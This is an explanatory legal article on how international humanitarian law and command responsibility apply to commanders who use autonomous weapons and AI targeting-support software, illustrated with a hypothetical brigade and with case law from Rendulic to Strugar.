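# Commanders' duties to manage information from autonomous weapons and to supervise the people who use them

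## The weapons, the people and the rules of attack

A military commander who uses autonomous weapons, or software that recommends targets, must know enough about them to keep attacks lawful and must supervise the subordinates who operate them. These duties come partly from international humanitarian law (IHL, also called the law of war), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and partly from the directives that defence ministries issue to their own forces. A commander is anyone with authority over subordinates and the power to prevent or punish their violations, so the term covers captains as well as generals. The duties are much older than the technology, but autonomy changes when a commander needs the information. A pilot with a guided bomb picks a building and releases the bomb shortly afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon may strike an hour or two after the last human decision, at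 a target that nobody had seen at the time of that decision.

### From activation to strike

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people affected by armed conflict, describes the sequence in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or electromagnetic signals. Its software compares the measurements with a target profile, which is a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of armoured vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. Neil Davison, a policy adviser at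 the ICRC, explains in the organisation's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle, not the user, triggers the strike.

The user therefore knows the profile and the area, but may not know which object will match, when, or exactly where. Such weapons need no input after activation, which is largely why armed forces want them and why lawyers worry about them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) points out that they can work where no communications link exists and react faster than weapons that wait for a person.

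Israel's Harpy, an example already in service, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It homes in on radar emissions. According to the law-journal article *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (WJLTA, 2021), it can loiter for up to two and a half hours after launch, commonly with specific objectives already programmed. The traffic in an area can change completely in that time. Many older missiles and torpedoes also select a target after being fired into an area, as the ICRC (2016) observed, but loitering weapons have more freedom in when and where they attack.

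### Software that recommends

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions, leaving the decision to a person. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* lists satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as typical inputs. Some systems only flag information that looks relevant. Others predict events, such as where enemy troops will move, or propose an action.

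The best-known example is Israel's Lavender, although most of what the public knows about it comes from press reports. Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine described software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, whom human officers then approved as targets. The Israeli military disputes that account and describes its systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence. Estimating civilian casualties is a less contested use. The ICRC notes that commanders in some states use a computerised estimate as one source of information when they judge a planned attack.

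*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support software by their place in the targeting cycle, the routine by which armed forces set objectives, find targets and choose the means of attack, carry out the attack, and assess the result. An autonomous weapon acts only during the attack, while decision-support software can shape several steps, including drawing up a target list days earlier. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may strike it at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes no harm until a person acts on it.

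That extra step is a safeguard only if the person uses it. Commanders want the software largely because it is quick. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes officers who must quickly combine large amounts of information to make life-and-death decisions. The ICRC accepts that careful use can speed up analysis and reduce civilian harm, but warns that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation. Either can happen in the same headquarters, depending on whether its officers use the time they save for checking.

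### Approving, watching, or neither

The usual terms for a human's relation to the system after activation are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

A person in the loop approves each engagement. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who approves "any tank of that model on this road" has therefore approved a class of objects without selecting a target, and a weapon that then finds its own tank is autonomous under the directive.

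A person on the loop watches the weapon select and engage targets by itself and can stop it. Close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, commonly work this way. The Department of Defense expects the design to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. Whether they can do so depends on how many seconds they have, and some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. Under the directive, a weapon that an operator can stop is still an autonomous weapon.

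A person out of the loop activates the weapon and afterwards neither approves its strikes nor has the means to stop them.

These arrangements describe how a unit uses a weapon at least as much as they describe the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the American definitions because many existing weapons, such as the C-RAM defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, fit several of them depending on the mode. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) concludes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. A commander can do much of her work without settling the definition, but she needs to know who will look at the target before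 a strike, and for how long, in the mode her unit is using that day.

Even when a person reviews the information, the review may achieve little because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite evidence that should raise doubt. For example, an operator might approve a strike on a truck even though the video shows a family climbing down from the back, or ignore a tank in plain view because the software has not flagged it.

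### A brigade on a valley road

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander faces an enemy who brings troops and supplies forward along a valley road. The enemy uses tanks, armoured carriers and some requisitioned civilian trucks. Villagers drive the same kinds of truck to a market beside the road. The brigade has loitering munitions that can search the road for military vehicles, and the commander may use them in either of two modes.

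In the first mode, the munitions attack by themselves within operating limits, which are the target types, area, duration and number of engagements that a commander allows. Operators watch a video feed and can call off a munition as long as the radio link holds. If the enemy jams the link in mid-flight, the weapon becomes unsupervised. In the second mode, each munition sends an image and a suggested identification to an operator, who approves or refuses. The hardware is the same in both modes, but in the second the onboard software acts as a decision-support system. Blanchard and Bruun have such cases in mind when they warn that the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can blur in practice.

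The valley is a harder setting than those where armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, armed forces today typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of the weapons in real time. The ICRC sees loitering munitions as part of a trend towards more kinds of target and looser conditions of use.

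Four kinds of people matter in the brigade:

- The commander decides whether to use the munitions at all, picks the mode and sets the operating limits.
- Her staff are the officers who collect information and prepare plans. The intelligence officer estimates who drives on the road and at what hours, and the operations officer turns the commander's decision into a written order.
- The legal adviser, a military lawyer, tells her whether the plan is lawful and what would make it so. The adviser does not take the decision for her.
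- The operators are the subordinates who set up the munitions, watch them or approve their actions. They can also override a system, which means rejecting, stopping or changing what it recommends or does.

Orders go down from the brigade through a battalion and a company to the operators, and each level adds detail. A company commander may narrow the brigade's operating limits, for instance by closing the road to attacks on market days, but may not widen them. Reports come back up the same route and cover strikes, refusals, lost links, vehicles that the software misread, and civilians where the plan had none. Somebody at every level decides what to pass on, so the brigade commander will see only a fraction of what the operators see, and she depends on having told people beforehand which facts she wants. CSET proposes adding a "responsible AI officer" to each unit, who would record flaws and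 user mistakes and report them upwards, much as safety officers already do with accidents.

These people share responsibility. The Department of Defense asks everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care. It is less clear how their separate contributions combine in law. According to Boulanin and colleagues, states have yet to settle whether one person or several are responsible for the decision to use such a weapon, and how each person's part contributes to the whole.

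### Three rules for every attack

An attack with any weapon must satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The ICRC reads these rules as binding people, who must themselves judge whether an attack they plan, decide upon or carry out is lawful, though machines can do technical tasks along the way. Boulanin and colleagues describe a less strict view, on which IHL regulates effects, so any mix of humans and machines is acceptable as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. The three rules have the same content on either view.

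Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked either. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank almost always qualifies because it is military by nature. A requisitioned truck qualifies only while the enemy is using it, and to a sensor it may look just like a truck taking vegetables to market. In a similar example from the ICRC, a user activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That attack is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous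 weapons to objects that are military by nature. Existing law doesn't expressly set this limit, but it makes attacks on objects that qualify only by location, purpose or use much harder to justify.

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law sets no ratio between the two. The commander compares them before the attack, based on what she can reasonably foresee, including indirect harm such as the effects of cutting a village's water supply. A strike on a tank may be proportionate on an empty stretch of road and disproportionate beside the market, so a commander who does not know where the strike will fall has to consider both places. Several states weigh the harm against the advantage of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such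 as strikes on several radars to open a way through an air-defence system, but otherwise wants each strike weighed separately. On the ICRC's approach, the brigade could treat strikes on one enemy convoy as a single attack, but not strikes on every vehicle that its munitions happen to find in an afternoon.

Precautions are the practical steps that reduce harm to civilians. Those who plan and decide on attacks must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible given the humanitarian and military circumstances. In the ICRC's view, a commander cannot use her choice of weapon to excuse a missing precaution. If the brigade could have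 used the approval mode, and an operator would have had time to notice the vegetables, the rule may have required that mode. Approval must be more than a formality. The ICRC uses the phrase "human rubber stamp" for an officer who launches an attack solely on the software's output, without weighing the other information reasonably available.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and the commander must have done this thinking by then. The ICRC argues that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, because no human takes part in selecting the target after that. On that view, she must satisfy herself before activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. She can manage this only if the operating limits are tight enough to keep the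 number of possible outcomes small. If the brigade launches its munitions at dawn and they can stay up until mid-morning, she must consider the market traffic before the first launch.

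## What the law requires commanders to do

The fullest written version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty governing international armed conflicts. Four of its articles contain most of a commander's duties, though none mentions software. Article 57 lists the precautions to take in an attack and applies directly to the people who plan and decide on attacks. The other three apply to states, which must then impose the duties on their commanders through military law and orders. Article 82 requires states to provide legal advisers, Article 83 requires them to teach the law to their forces, and Article 87 concerns the commander's duty to keep subordinates within the law.

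### States and groups outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel and India have never ratified the Protocol, but customary law still binds them. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow in practice and accept as law. The ICRC collected evidence of that practice, and *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) summarises the findings and lists the rules. The table compares the four articles with customary law.

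| Duty | States that have not ratified the Protocol | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Take precautions in attack (Article 57) | Binding in international and civil wars | Binding |
| Provide legal advisers (Article 82) | Binding in international and civil wars | Not binding |
| Teach IHL to the armed forces (Article 83) | Binding in international and civil wars | Binding |
| Prevent and punish subordinates' war crimes (part of Article 87) | Binding in international and civil wars | Binding on their commanders |

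The customary rules do not fully match Articles 57 and 87. Article 57 includes a duty to prefer the less dangerous of two similar targets, which is only "arguably" customary in civil wars. Article 87 covers all breaches, whereas the customary rule in the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* covers only war crimes and other international crimes. A careless attack is often not an international crime. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) points out that international law does not make it a crime to neglect the duty to take precautions. If an American operator skips a check that he had time to make, customary law does not clearly oblige his commander to punish him. The United States must still ensure that its forces respect the law, and its own regulations may be stricter.

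### Article 57: precautions in attack

Article 57 begins with a duty of "constant care" to spare civilians. This duty applies to all military operations, so it covers a munition that is only filming traffic. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from NATO's cyber defence centre, explains that attacks carry additional duties because they put civilians at significant risk.

Most of these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the brigade, that includes others besides the commander. The operations officer who writes the order is planning an attack, and the company commander who chooses the hours is deciding on part of one. An operator who approves single engagements arguably decides on an attack each time. Switzerland once entered a reservation that confined these duties to commanders at battalion level and above, but withdrew it in 2005.

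Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They therefore need information about the particular object as well as its type. If a vehicle matches the target profile for a troop carrier, the operator learns only that it resembles one. Some armies build their ambulances, which the law protects, on the same hull. To recognize an ambulance, the operator needs to see its red cross or know that the enemy's medical company uses the road, and the profile may include neither.

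Planners also need to know how often the software is wrong. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that commanders must know how reliably a system identifies military targets and how often, in tests, it mistook civilian objects for them. These rates are of little use without a count of the traffic. Suppose the brigade's software flags 95 of every 100 troop carriers and, by mistake, 2 of every 100 civilian trucks. On a market morning with 10 carriers and 500 civilian trucks on the road, it will flag nine or ten carriers and about ten trucks, so about half of its alerts will be wrong. At night, with 10 carriers and only 20 trucks, it will usually flag no trucks. The software's error rates are the same both times, so the commander can tell how many alerts are likely to be wrong only because her intelligence officer has counted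 the trucks.

Commanders must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, so if several weapons would achieve the same advantage and all would satisfy proportionality, they must use the one that endangers civilians least. Miller gives the example of attack helicopters, which might be safer for civilians along a road than an autonomous anti-tank weapon. But the commander may want the helicopters over the towns, where a pilot's view of the scene is more useful, and that can be a good reason to use the autonomous weapon on the road. Miller adds that a very reliable autonomous weapon could count as a precaution, much as a precision-guided bomb does now. To make either argument, a commander needs error rates for people as well as machines, measured in similar conditions, and not only the manufacturer's figure for the machine.

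A commander must also refrain from any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can estimate casualties, but she has to know what the estimate is based on. One based on where people sleep, for example, will miss the civilians at a market. She must then weigh the expected harm against the military advantage herself.

Where several targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires the commander to attack the one that poses the least danger to civilians. A loitering munition that strikes the first vehicle to match its profile does not compare targets. The commander can make the comparison in advance and keep the munitions to the stretch of road where a strike would do least harm. Warnings also need planning. She cannot tell the villagers when or where a munition will strike, but she can often warn them to stay off a named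 road between certain hours.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies to anyone who can stop it, including the operator with the video feed, because the law does not assign the duty to a particular person. The duty arises when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would kill too many civilians. Somebody must therefore receive new information after launch, understand it and still have time to act. If the enemy jams the radio link, the brigade will receive no new information, but the commander is still responsible for the decision to fly a weapon that nobody may be able to watch. That decision is a choice of means, and she has to justify it before launch.

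Miller proposes deciding beforehand what the weapon will do if it loses contact. It may continue attacking only if the circumstances would justify using it without supervision, and must otherwise stop. If a weapon cannot be given such an instruction and jamming is likely, he says the commander should plan as if nobody were supervising it. For the brigade, this could mean setting a munition to continue at night on the empty upper road but to break off near the market.

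### Feasible precautions and the reasonable commander

Most of these duties extend only to what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal called the obligation "high but not absolute". It said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct her forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets, but that she has some discretion over which means to use.

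Which precautions are feasible depends on equipment, time and danger. A brigade with a spare drone can look at the road again before an attack, but an isolated company under fire may not be able to. Lawyers disagree about how much the risk to the attacker's own troops should count. A unit that has learned how to spot the market trucks can no longer claim that doing so is impracticable. New software may therefore add to a commander's duties. If it can compare a suggested target with the morning's drone images in ten seconds, that check becomes feasible in many attacks where it wasn't before.

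Courts then have to decide whether she used her information properly. The usual starting point is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops retreated through northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him and ordered the destruction of houses, roads and anything else that might shelter or help them. The pursuit he feared did not come. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg found that, with hindsight, the destruction had not been necessary. It nevertheless acquitted him on that charge, because it judged the conditions "as they appeared to the defendant at the time", and on those he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary. (It convicted him on other charges.)

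The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a stricter test in its 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. They applied a similar standard to the choice of target, requiring an attacker to reasonably believe, based on the available information, that the target is military.

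Both judgments exclude hindsight, but Rendulic's honesty was a major reason for his acquittal, and honesty is not enough under the Galić test. Suppose the brigade commander approves a strike at nine o'clock because the software reports a convoy. Twenty minutes earlier, one of her own drones photographed stalls and families at the same spot, but nobody opened the picture. She may sincerely have believed that the road was clear of civilians, but a reasonable commander with that drone would have had somebody look at its pictures.

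States have described the relevant information in different ways. Austria declared on ratification that a commander's decision is judged on the information "actually available" when she makes it. The United Kingdom refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available". The difference could be important for software. A test report in the ministry's files, showing that the system misreads trucks in low sun, is not actually available to the brigade. It may well be reasonably available if the brigade could have obtained it by sending one message. But if the manufacturer changed the software overnight and told nobody, the commander has a good defence, and whoever allowed the change has to account for it.

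### Output that nobody in the unit can explain

Suppose an operator's screen shows a truck labelled "military" with a score of 93 per cent, and no one in the brigade can explain why the software labelled it that way. May the commander allow a strike based on that output?

The Protocol does not require an explanation of how a system identifies targets. The Galić test requires a reasonable belief, and a long record of accurate identifications can support one. Soldiers trust mine-detection dogs without knowing how the dogs detect mines. Miller quotes Michael Meier, a senior adviser to the US Army on the law of war, who says the deciding question is whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable. Tests can provide that confidence. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a lawful user must be able to foresee a weapon's effects reliably. A user can do this without being able to explain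 how the weapon works.

A test record is an average over the conditions of the test, so somebody has to know what the software responds to before they can tell whether the record still holds on a market day. If the software has learned that military trucks travel close together, it may classify a line of farmers driving to market as a supply column. A dog's handler knows roughly what upsets the dog, but the brigade may have no idea what causes its software to make mistakes. An unexplained score of 93 per cent is also hard to combine with other evidence, because nobody can check the reasons behind it. When an intelligence officer says that a truck is military because it left an ammunition depot at six, a colleague can check the depot.

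Whether a commander can rely on an unexplained score depends on the target. If tests in similar terrain show that the software almost never mistakes anything else for a tank, and the road is empty of civilians, she can reasonably rely on it without knowing how it works. A score for a truck doesn't address the legal question unless it reflects whether the enemy is using the truck at the time. The Protocol also requires commanders to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. An unexplained score is therefore a poor reason to destroy a truck, though it is a good reason to look at it more closely. A shortage of time may excuse the commander from a further check, but she still needs grounds for believing that the truck is military.

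When nobody in the unit can explain an output, somebody elsewhere sometimes can, such as an engineer at the ministry. Miller holds that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and may not rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates that they should have known were unreliable. A commander whose own operators have been reporting misread trucks for a week therefore has a weak excuse for relying on headquarters' assurance that the system works.

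If an autonomous weapon does something unexpected and no investigator can find out why, Miller expects that commanders will have to restrict its use severely or stop using it. For this reason, he considers software whose reasoning people can review essential to lawful use. That seems too strong as a general rule, since careful tests might reproduce a fault and show when it occurs even if nobody can explain how the software works. But a brigade in the middle of a campaign probably could not run such tests.

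### Articles 82 and 83: legal advice and instruction

Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available, "when necessary", to commanders "at the appropriate level". They help commanders apply the law and advise on how to teach it. The duty applies in both peacetime and war. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, some states appoint advisers at nearly every level of command, others only at higher headquarters and military academies, so a brigade may have its own lawyer or may have to telephone one. The United States accepts this article, although it objects to much of the Protocol. Armed groups have no such duty, but the ICRC says the lack of an adviser never justifies a violation.

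The article presupposes that the adviser knows the facts. For an ordinary shell, she can usually get the relevant ones, such as blast radius and accuracy, from the staff. For the brigade's munitions, she also needs the target profile, the test results, the traffic figures and the weapon's behaviour when it loses contact. A lawyer who has only been told that the system "identifies military vehicles" can't say whether the plan is lawful. If operators are to approve targets within seconds, no lawyer will review each one, so most of her advice must go into the operating limits before launch. A company commander who wants to use the munitions outside those limits during the night needs a way to reach her.

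The decision remains the commander's, so a lawyer's signature is no defence for a commander who withheld the reports of misidentified trucks from that lawyer. The article also does not allow software to replace the legal adviser. A program that checks a target against a list of protected sites may help the adviser, but the state must still provide an adviser.

Article 83 requires states to spread knowledge of the law as widely as possible and to include it in military instruction. Authorities responsible for applying the Protocol in wartime, plainly including commanders, must also be "fully acquainted" with the text. The article covers instruction in the law and does not mention teaching people how a weapon works.

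An operator who knows the law can still break it if he doesn't understand the machine. He may know that he mustn't attack ambulances but wrongly assume that the software recognises them. The duty to verify targets helps to close this gap, because people need to know what the software checks to know what they must check themselves. A state that teaches the law of targeting without teaching the limits of its targeting software has arguably met the wording of Article 83, but it has not prepared its forces to comply with Article 57.

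### Article 87: preventing and responding to breaches

Article 87 requires states to place three sets of duties on commanders. Commanders must prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol and, where necessary, suppress them and report them to the competent authorities. They must make sure, in keeping with their level of responsibility, that subordinates know their obligations. If commanders are aware that subordinates have committed or are going to commit a breach, they must take steps to prevent such breaches and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or penal action.

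These duties extend beyond soldiers to "other persons under their control". A manufacturer's technician who updates the brigade's software at its base could be one of them, if the commander actually controls his work. How much a commander must do depends on her rank. The brigade commander can require every battalion to train its operators on the ambulance problem. A company commander should know that one of her operators approves everything he sees.

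Commanders' duties under Article 87 depend mostly on information about people, but the systems produce information mostly about targets, so commanders have to work out from it how operators are behaving. Suppose the system's log shows that an operator approved sixty recommendations in a row, at about four seconds each. The target list might look normal, but a commander who saw the approval times would have reason to suspect that he was verifying nothing. Her duty to take steps against a breach depends on her being aware of it, and she won't become aware of this pattern if nobody reads the log. However, Article 86, which governs liability for failing to act, also counts information that should have led her to the right conclusion, so she could still be liable if she left the log unread.

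A bad strike alone also doesn't establish that there was a breach. If a munition destroys a truck full of vegetables, the cause may be a fault, operating limits that were too loose, or an operator who ignored his screen. Only some of these would be breaches, and the commander can't tell from the wreck which one occurred. To find out whether she has a breach to report, she has to preserve the system's records and pass the matter to people who can investigate.

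### Miller's three requirements

Miller uses these duties to define "meaningful human control", which many participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons want over such weapons. The United States has objected that the phrase is ambiguous, since one state may take it to mean direct control of every action and another only that the weapon carries out the commander's intention. Miller defines it as whatever control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Commanders have always relied on subordinates to use force, which they control by planning, training, restricting and investigating. He wants designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders can continue to do this.

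He concludes that a commander must be able to:

- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and convey this to her forces;
- limit, at the very least, the time and the area in which it operates;
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Commanders must understand an autonomous weapon because they have a duty to verify targets, and they must share that knowledge with their subordinates because they have a duty to prevent subordinates' breaches. Miller thinks the software's complexity will require a substantial national training programme before commanders may use such weapons in combat.

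He illustrates the limits on time and area with an imaginary anti-tank weapon that raises false alarms slightly more often than a human does. The commander can limit its use to stretches of road far from towns and to hours with little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she may also need measures such as digital no-fire areas around hospitals and crowded districts. If the weapon cannot tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, even those measures may not be enough, and a person will have to approve or supervise the strikes. Limits on time and area are thus the minimum in his model, and more control is needed when more civilians are present or the system is less capable.

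A commander's confidence in a weapon stays reasonable over time because she can have its failures investigated. Miller compares an autonomous weapon with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray. The first such accident is probably not a violation, because the commander had good reason to trust the guidance. If she then fails to have it investigated and keeps dropping the bombs where they might miss again, she breaches her duties. He expects experts at a high level to investigate, leaving the brigade commander to report the incident and decide what to do with her remaining munitions in the meantime.

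No treaty contains this list. The limits on time and area have the firmest basis, because without them a commander could hardly assess proportionality. The ability to investigate the machine takes more steps to infer, because Article 87 requires commanders to deal with breaches, and a malfunction may not be a breach. Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless reach similar conditions by asking what compliance with IHL as a whole requires. They answer that people must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, keep those effects within the law, and trace them back to the individuals involved.

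### Whether the duties presuppose human subordinates

One could object that Miller has borrowed from the wrong part of the law. Article 87 concerns "members of the armed forces" and "other persons". Unlike a human subordinate, a loitering munition cannot learn the law, refuse an unlawful order, fear punishment or commit a breach. So when it destroys a truck of vegetables through no human fault, no subordinate has committed a wrong that the commander failed to prevent or punish. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor whom Miller cites, argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons create this kind of loophole.

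This is a correct reading of Article 87. Even if the law let machines carry out some duties under IHL, which is disputed, a machine could not stand trial, because the statute of the International Criminal Court covers only natural persons. Most of a commander's duties towards soldiers would be meaningless if applied to a munition.

However, Miller's model doesn't depend on that comparison, because its requirements concern the commander's own conduct. Article 57 already binds her when she plans or decides on an attack, whether or not she has a subordinate. If she launches munitions at dawn without asking about the market, she herself has failed to take precautions. Human subordinates also still set the target profile and watch the feed, and Article 87 applies to them in full. Dividing the work is harder, and Bo and colleagues find it unclear what a responsible chain of command looks like when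 developers and buyers contribute to a strike as well as planners and operators.

The objection is strongest where everyone acted reasonably and the weapon still did something nobody could have foreseen. Miller accepts that the commander would not be liable in that case. He denies that this is a loophole, since the same holds for any weapon that fails, and says an error can be truly unforeseeable only once. The comparison with other weapons is fair for a single munition with a faulty part but less convincing for software, because every copy may have the same flaw. If the brigade has twenty munitions in the air when the low sun first makes a vegetable truck look like a troop carrier, several may make the same mistake before anyone learns of the first. A commander who knows that her munitions share software can foresee that an error may be repeated, even if she can't foresee the error itself,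 which is a reason to launch fewer at a time and to cap the number of engagements.

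## When a commander is criminally liable for failing to know or act

A prosecutor who wants to convict a commander of an international crime has two routes. Direct liability covers what she does herself, such as launching a munition that she knows will hit a market. Command responsibility covers crimes that her subordinates commit, and it has four elements:

- The commander had effective control over a subordinate.
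- The subordinate committed a crime or was about to commit one.
- The commander knew this or had notice of it, meaning information that obliges a commander to inquire or act. (One court may not even require notice.)
- She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), adds a requirement that the crime be "a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The required strength of this causal link is unsettled. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, report that ICC judges disagreed about it in a single case. The trial judges accepted proof that the crimes would not have happened but for the commander's failure, other judges required only a high probability of this, and two appeal judges thought no causal link was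 necessary. The Yugoslavia tribunal did not require a causal link.

### Effective control

Effective control is the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. Formal rank creates only a presumption of it. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own army, the ICC's trial judges listed signs of effective control, including the ability to issue orders that troops obey, discipline and replace soldiers, start investigations, move forces in and out of the fighting, and control their weapons and money. Troops who ignore orders or answer only to someone else suggest that the commander lacks effective control.

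The brigade commander plainly controls her operators, but it is less clear whether she controls the manufacturer's technician. She may have effective control over him if she can order him to undo an update, remove him from the base and report him for prosecution. It is not enough that he usually takes her advice, because courts do not treat even strong influence as control.

A commander must also have control over the perpetrators when the crime happens. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges ruled in 2003 that a commander is not criminally liable for failing to punish crimes committed before she took command. Buchan and Tsagourias reject this limit because it undermines the doctrine's purpose, which is to make commanders enforce the law. Even with the limit, a commander who takes over munitions with a record of hitting civilian trucks has been warned that her next launch could do the same.

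### The subordinate's crime

According to Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, the prosecutor need not always identify the people who committed the crime, and it can be enough to show that they belonged to a unit the commander controlled. But somebody in the unit must have committed a crime, and most crimes have a mental element as well as a physical one. The ICC can convict a person of attacking civilians only if he did so intentionally. Its appeal judges have read the statute's general rule on intent as requiring virtual certainty that the consequences of an act will follow.

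Additional Protocol I sets a lower threshold, making it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary takes to include recklessness. A reckless person sees a serious risk and accepts it, whereas a careless one doesn't think about it. An operator's conduct may therefore be a crime before one court but not another, and his commander's liability varies accordingly.

### What counts as notice

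The modern law begins with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops massacred civilians in Manila and elsewhere while American attacks were disrupting his communications, and he said he had known nothing about the massacres. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 without identifying an order from him or a report that had reached him. It reasoned that a commander may be criminally liable when such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the Americans hanged him. Lawyers still argue about whether the commission inferred that he knew of the crimes or punished him without proof that he did.

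According to the ICRC, the drafters of Additional Protocol I drew on the principles of the post-war trials, but they wrote a narrower test. *Article 86* (ICRC, 1977) makes superiors answerable if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach. The prosecutor has to identify information the commander had and show what a commander should have concluded from it.

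The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute uses different words, "had reason to know", which its judges explained in the Čelebići case. Čelebići was a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. The trial judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, because the crimes were so frequent and notorious that he could not have missed them. In 2001 the appeal judges ruled that a superior has reason to know only if information available to him would have put him on notice. Failing to look for information is not in itself a crime. However, the information can be general, and the judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission.

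Two later cases concern how much risk the information must reveal. In 2004 the appeal judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, held that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. The case of Pavle Strugar shows what level of risk is enough. Strugar commanded Yugoslav forces around Dubrovnik, which had already shelled the city in October and November 1991. According to a summary by the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY, 2008), his troops shelled the Old Town again during an attack he had ordered on Srđ, the hill above it. Sadovic, in *Strugar Sentence Slashed on Appeal*, reports that the shelling killed two civilians and injured two more.

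The trial judges convicted Strugar of failing to stop the shelling and failing to punish those responsible, but they did not think the risk he knew of beforehand was clear enough to oblige him to prevent the shelling. The appeal judges found that the trial judges had required too clear a risk. A commander needs only information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and Strugar had it after two earlier bombardments. The appeal judges therefore also held him liable for failing to prevent the shelling. If the brigade's operators have already attacked market trucks twice and their commander orders a third operation beside the market, she is in much the same position.

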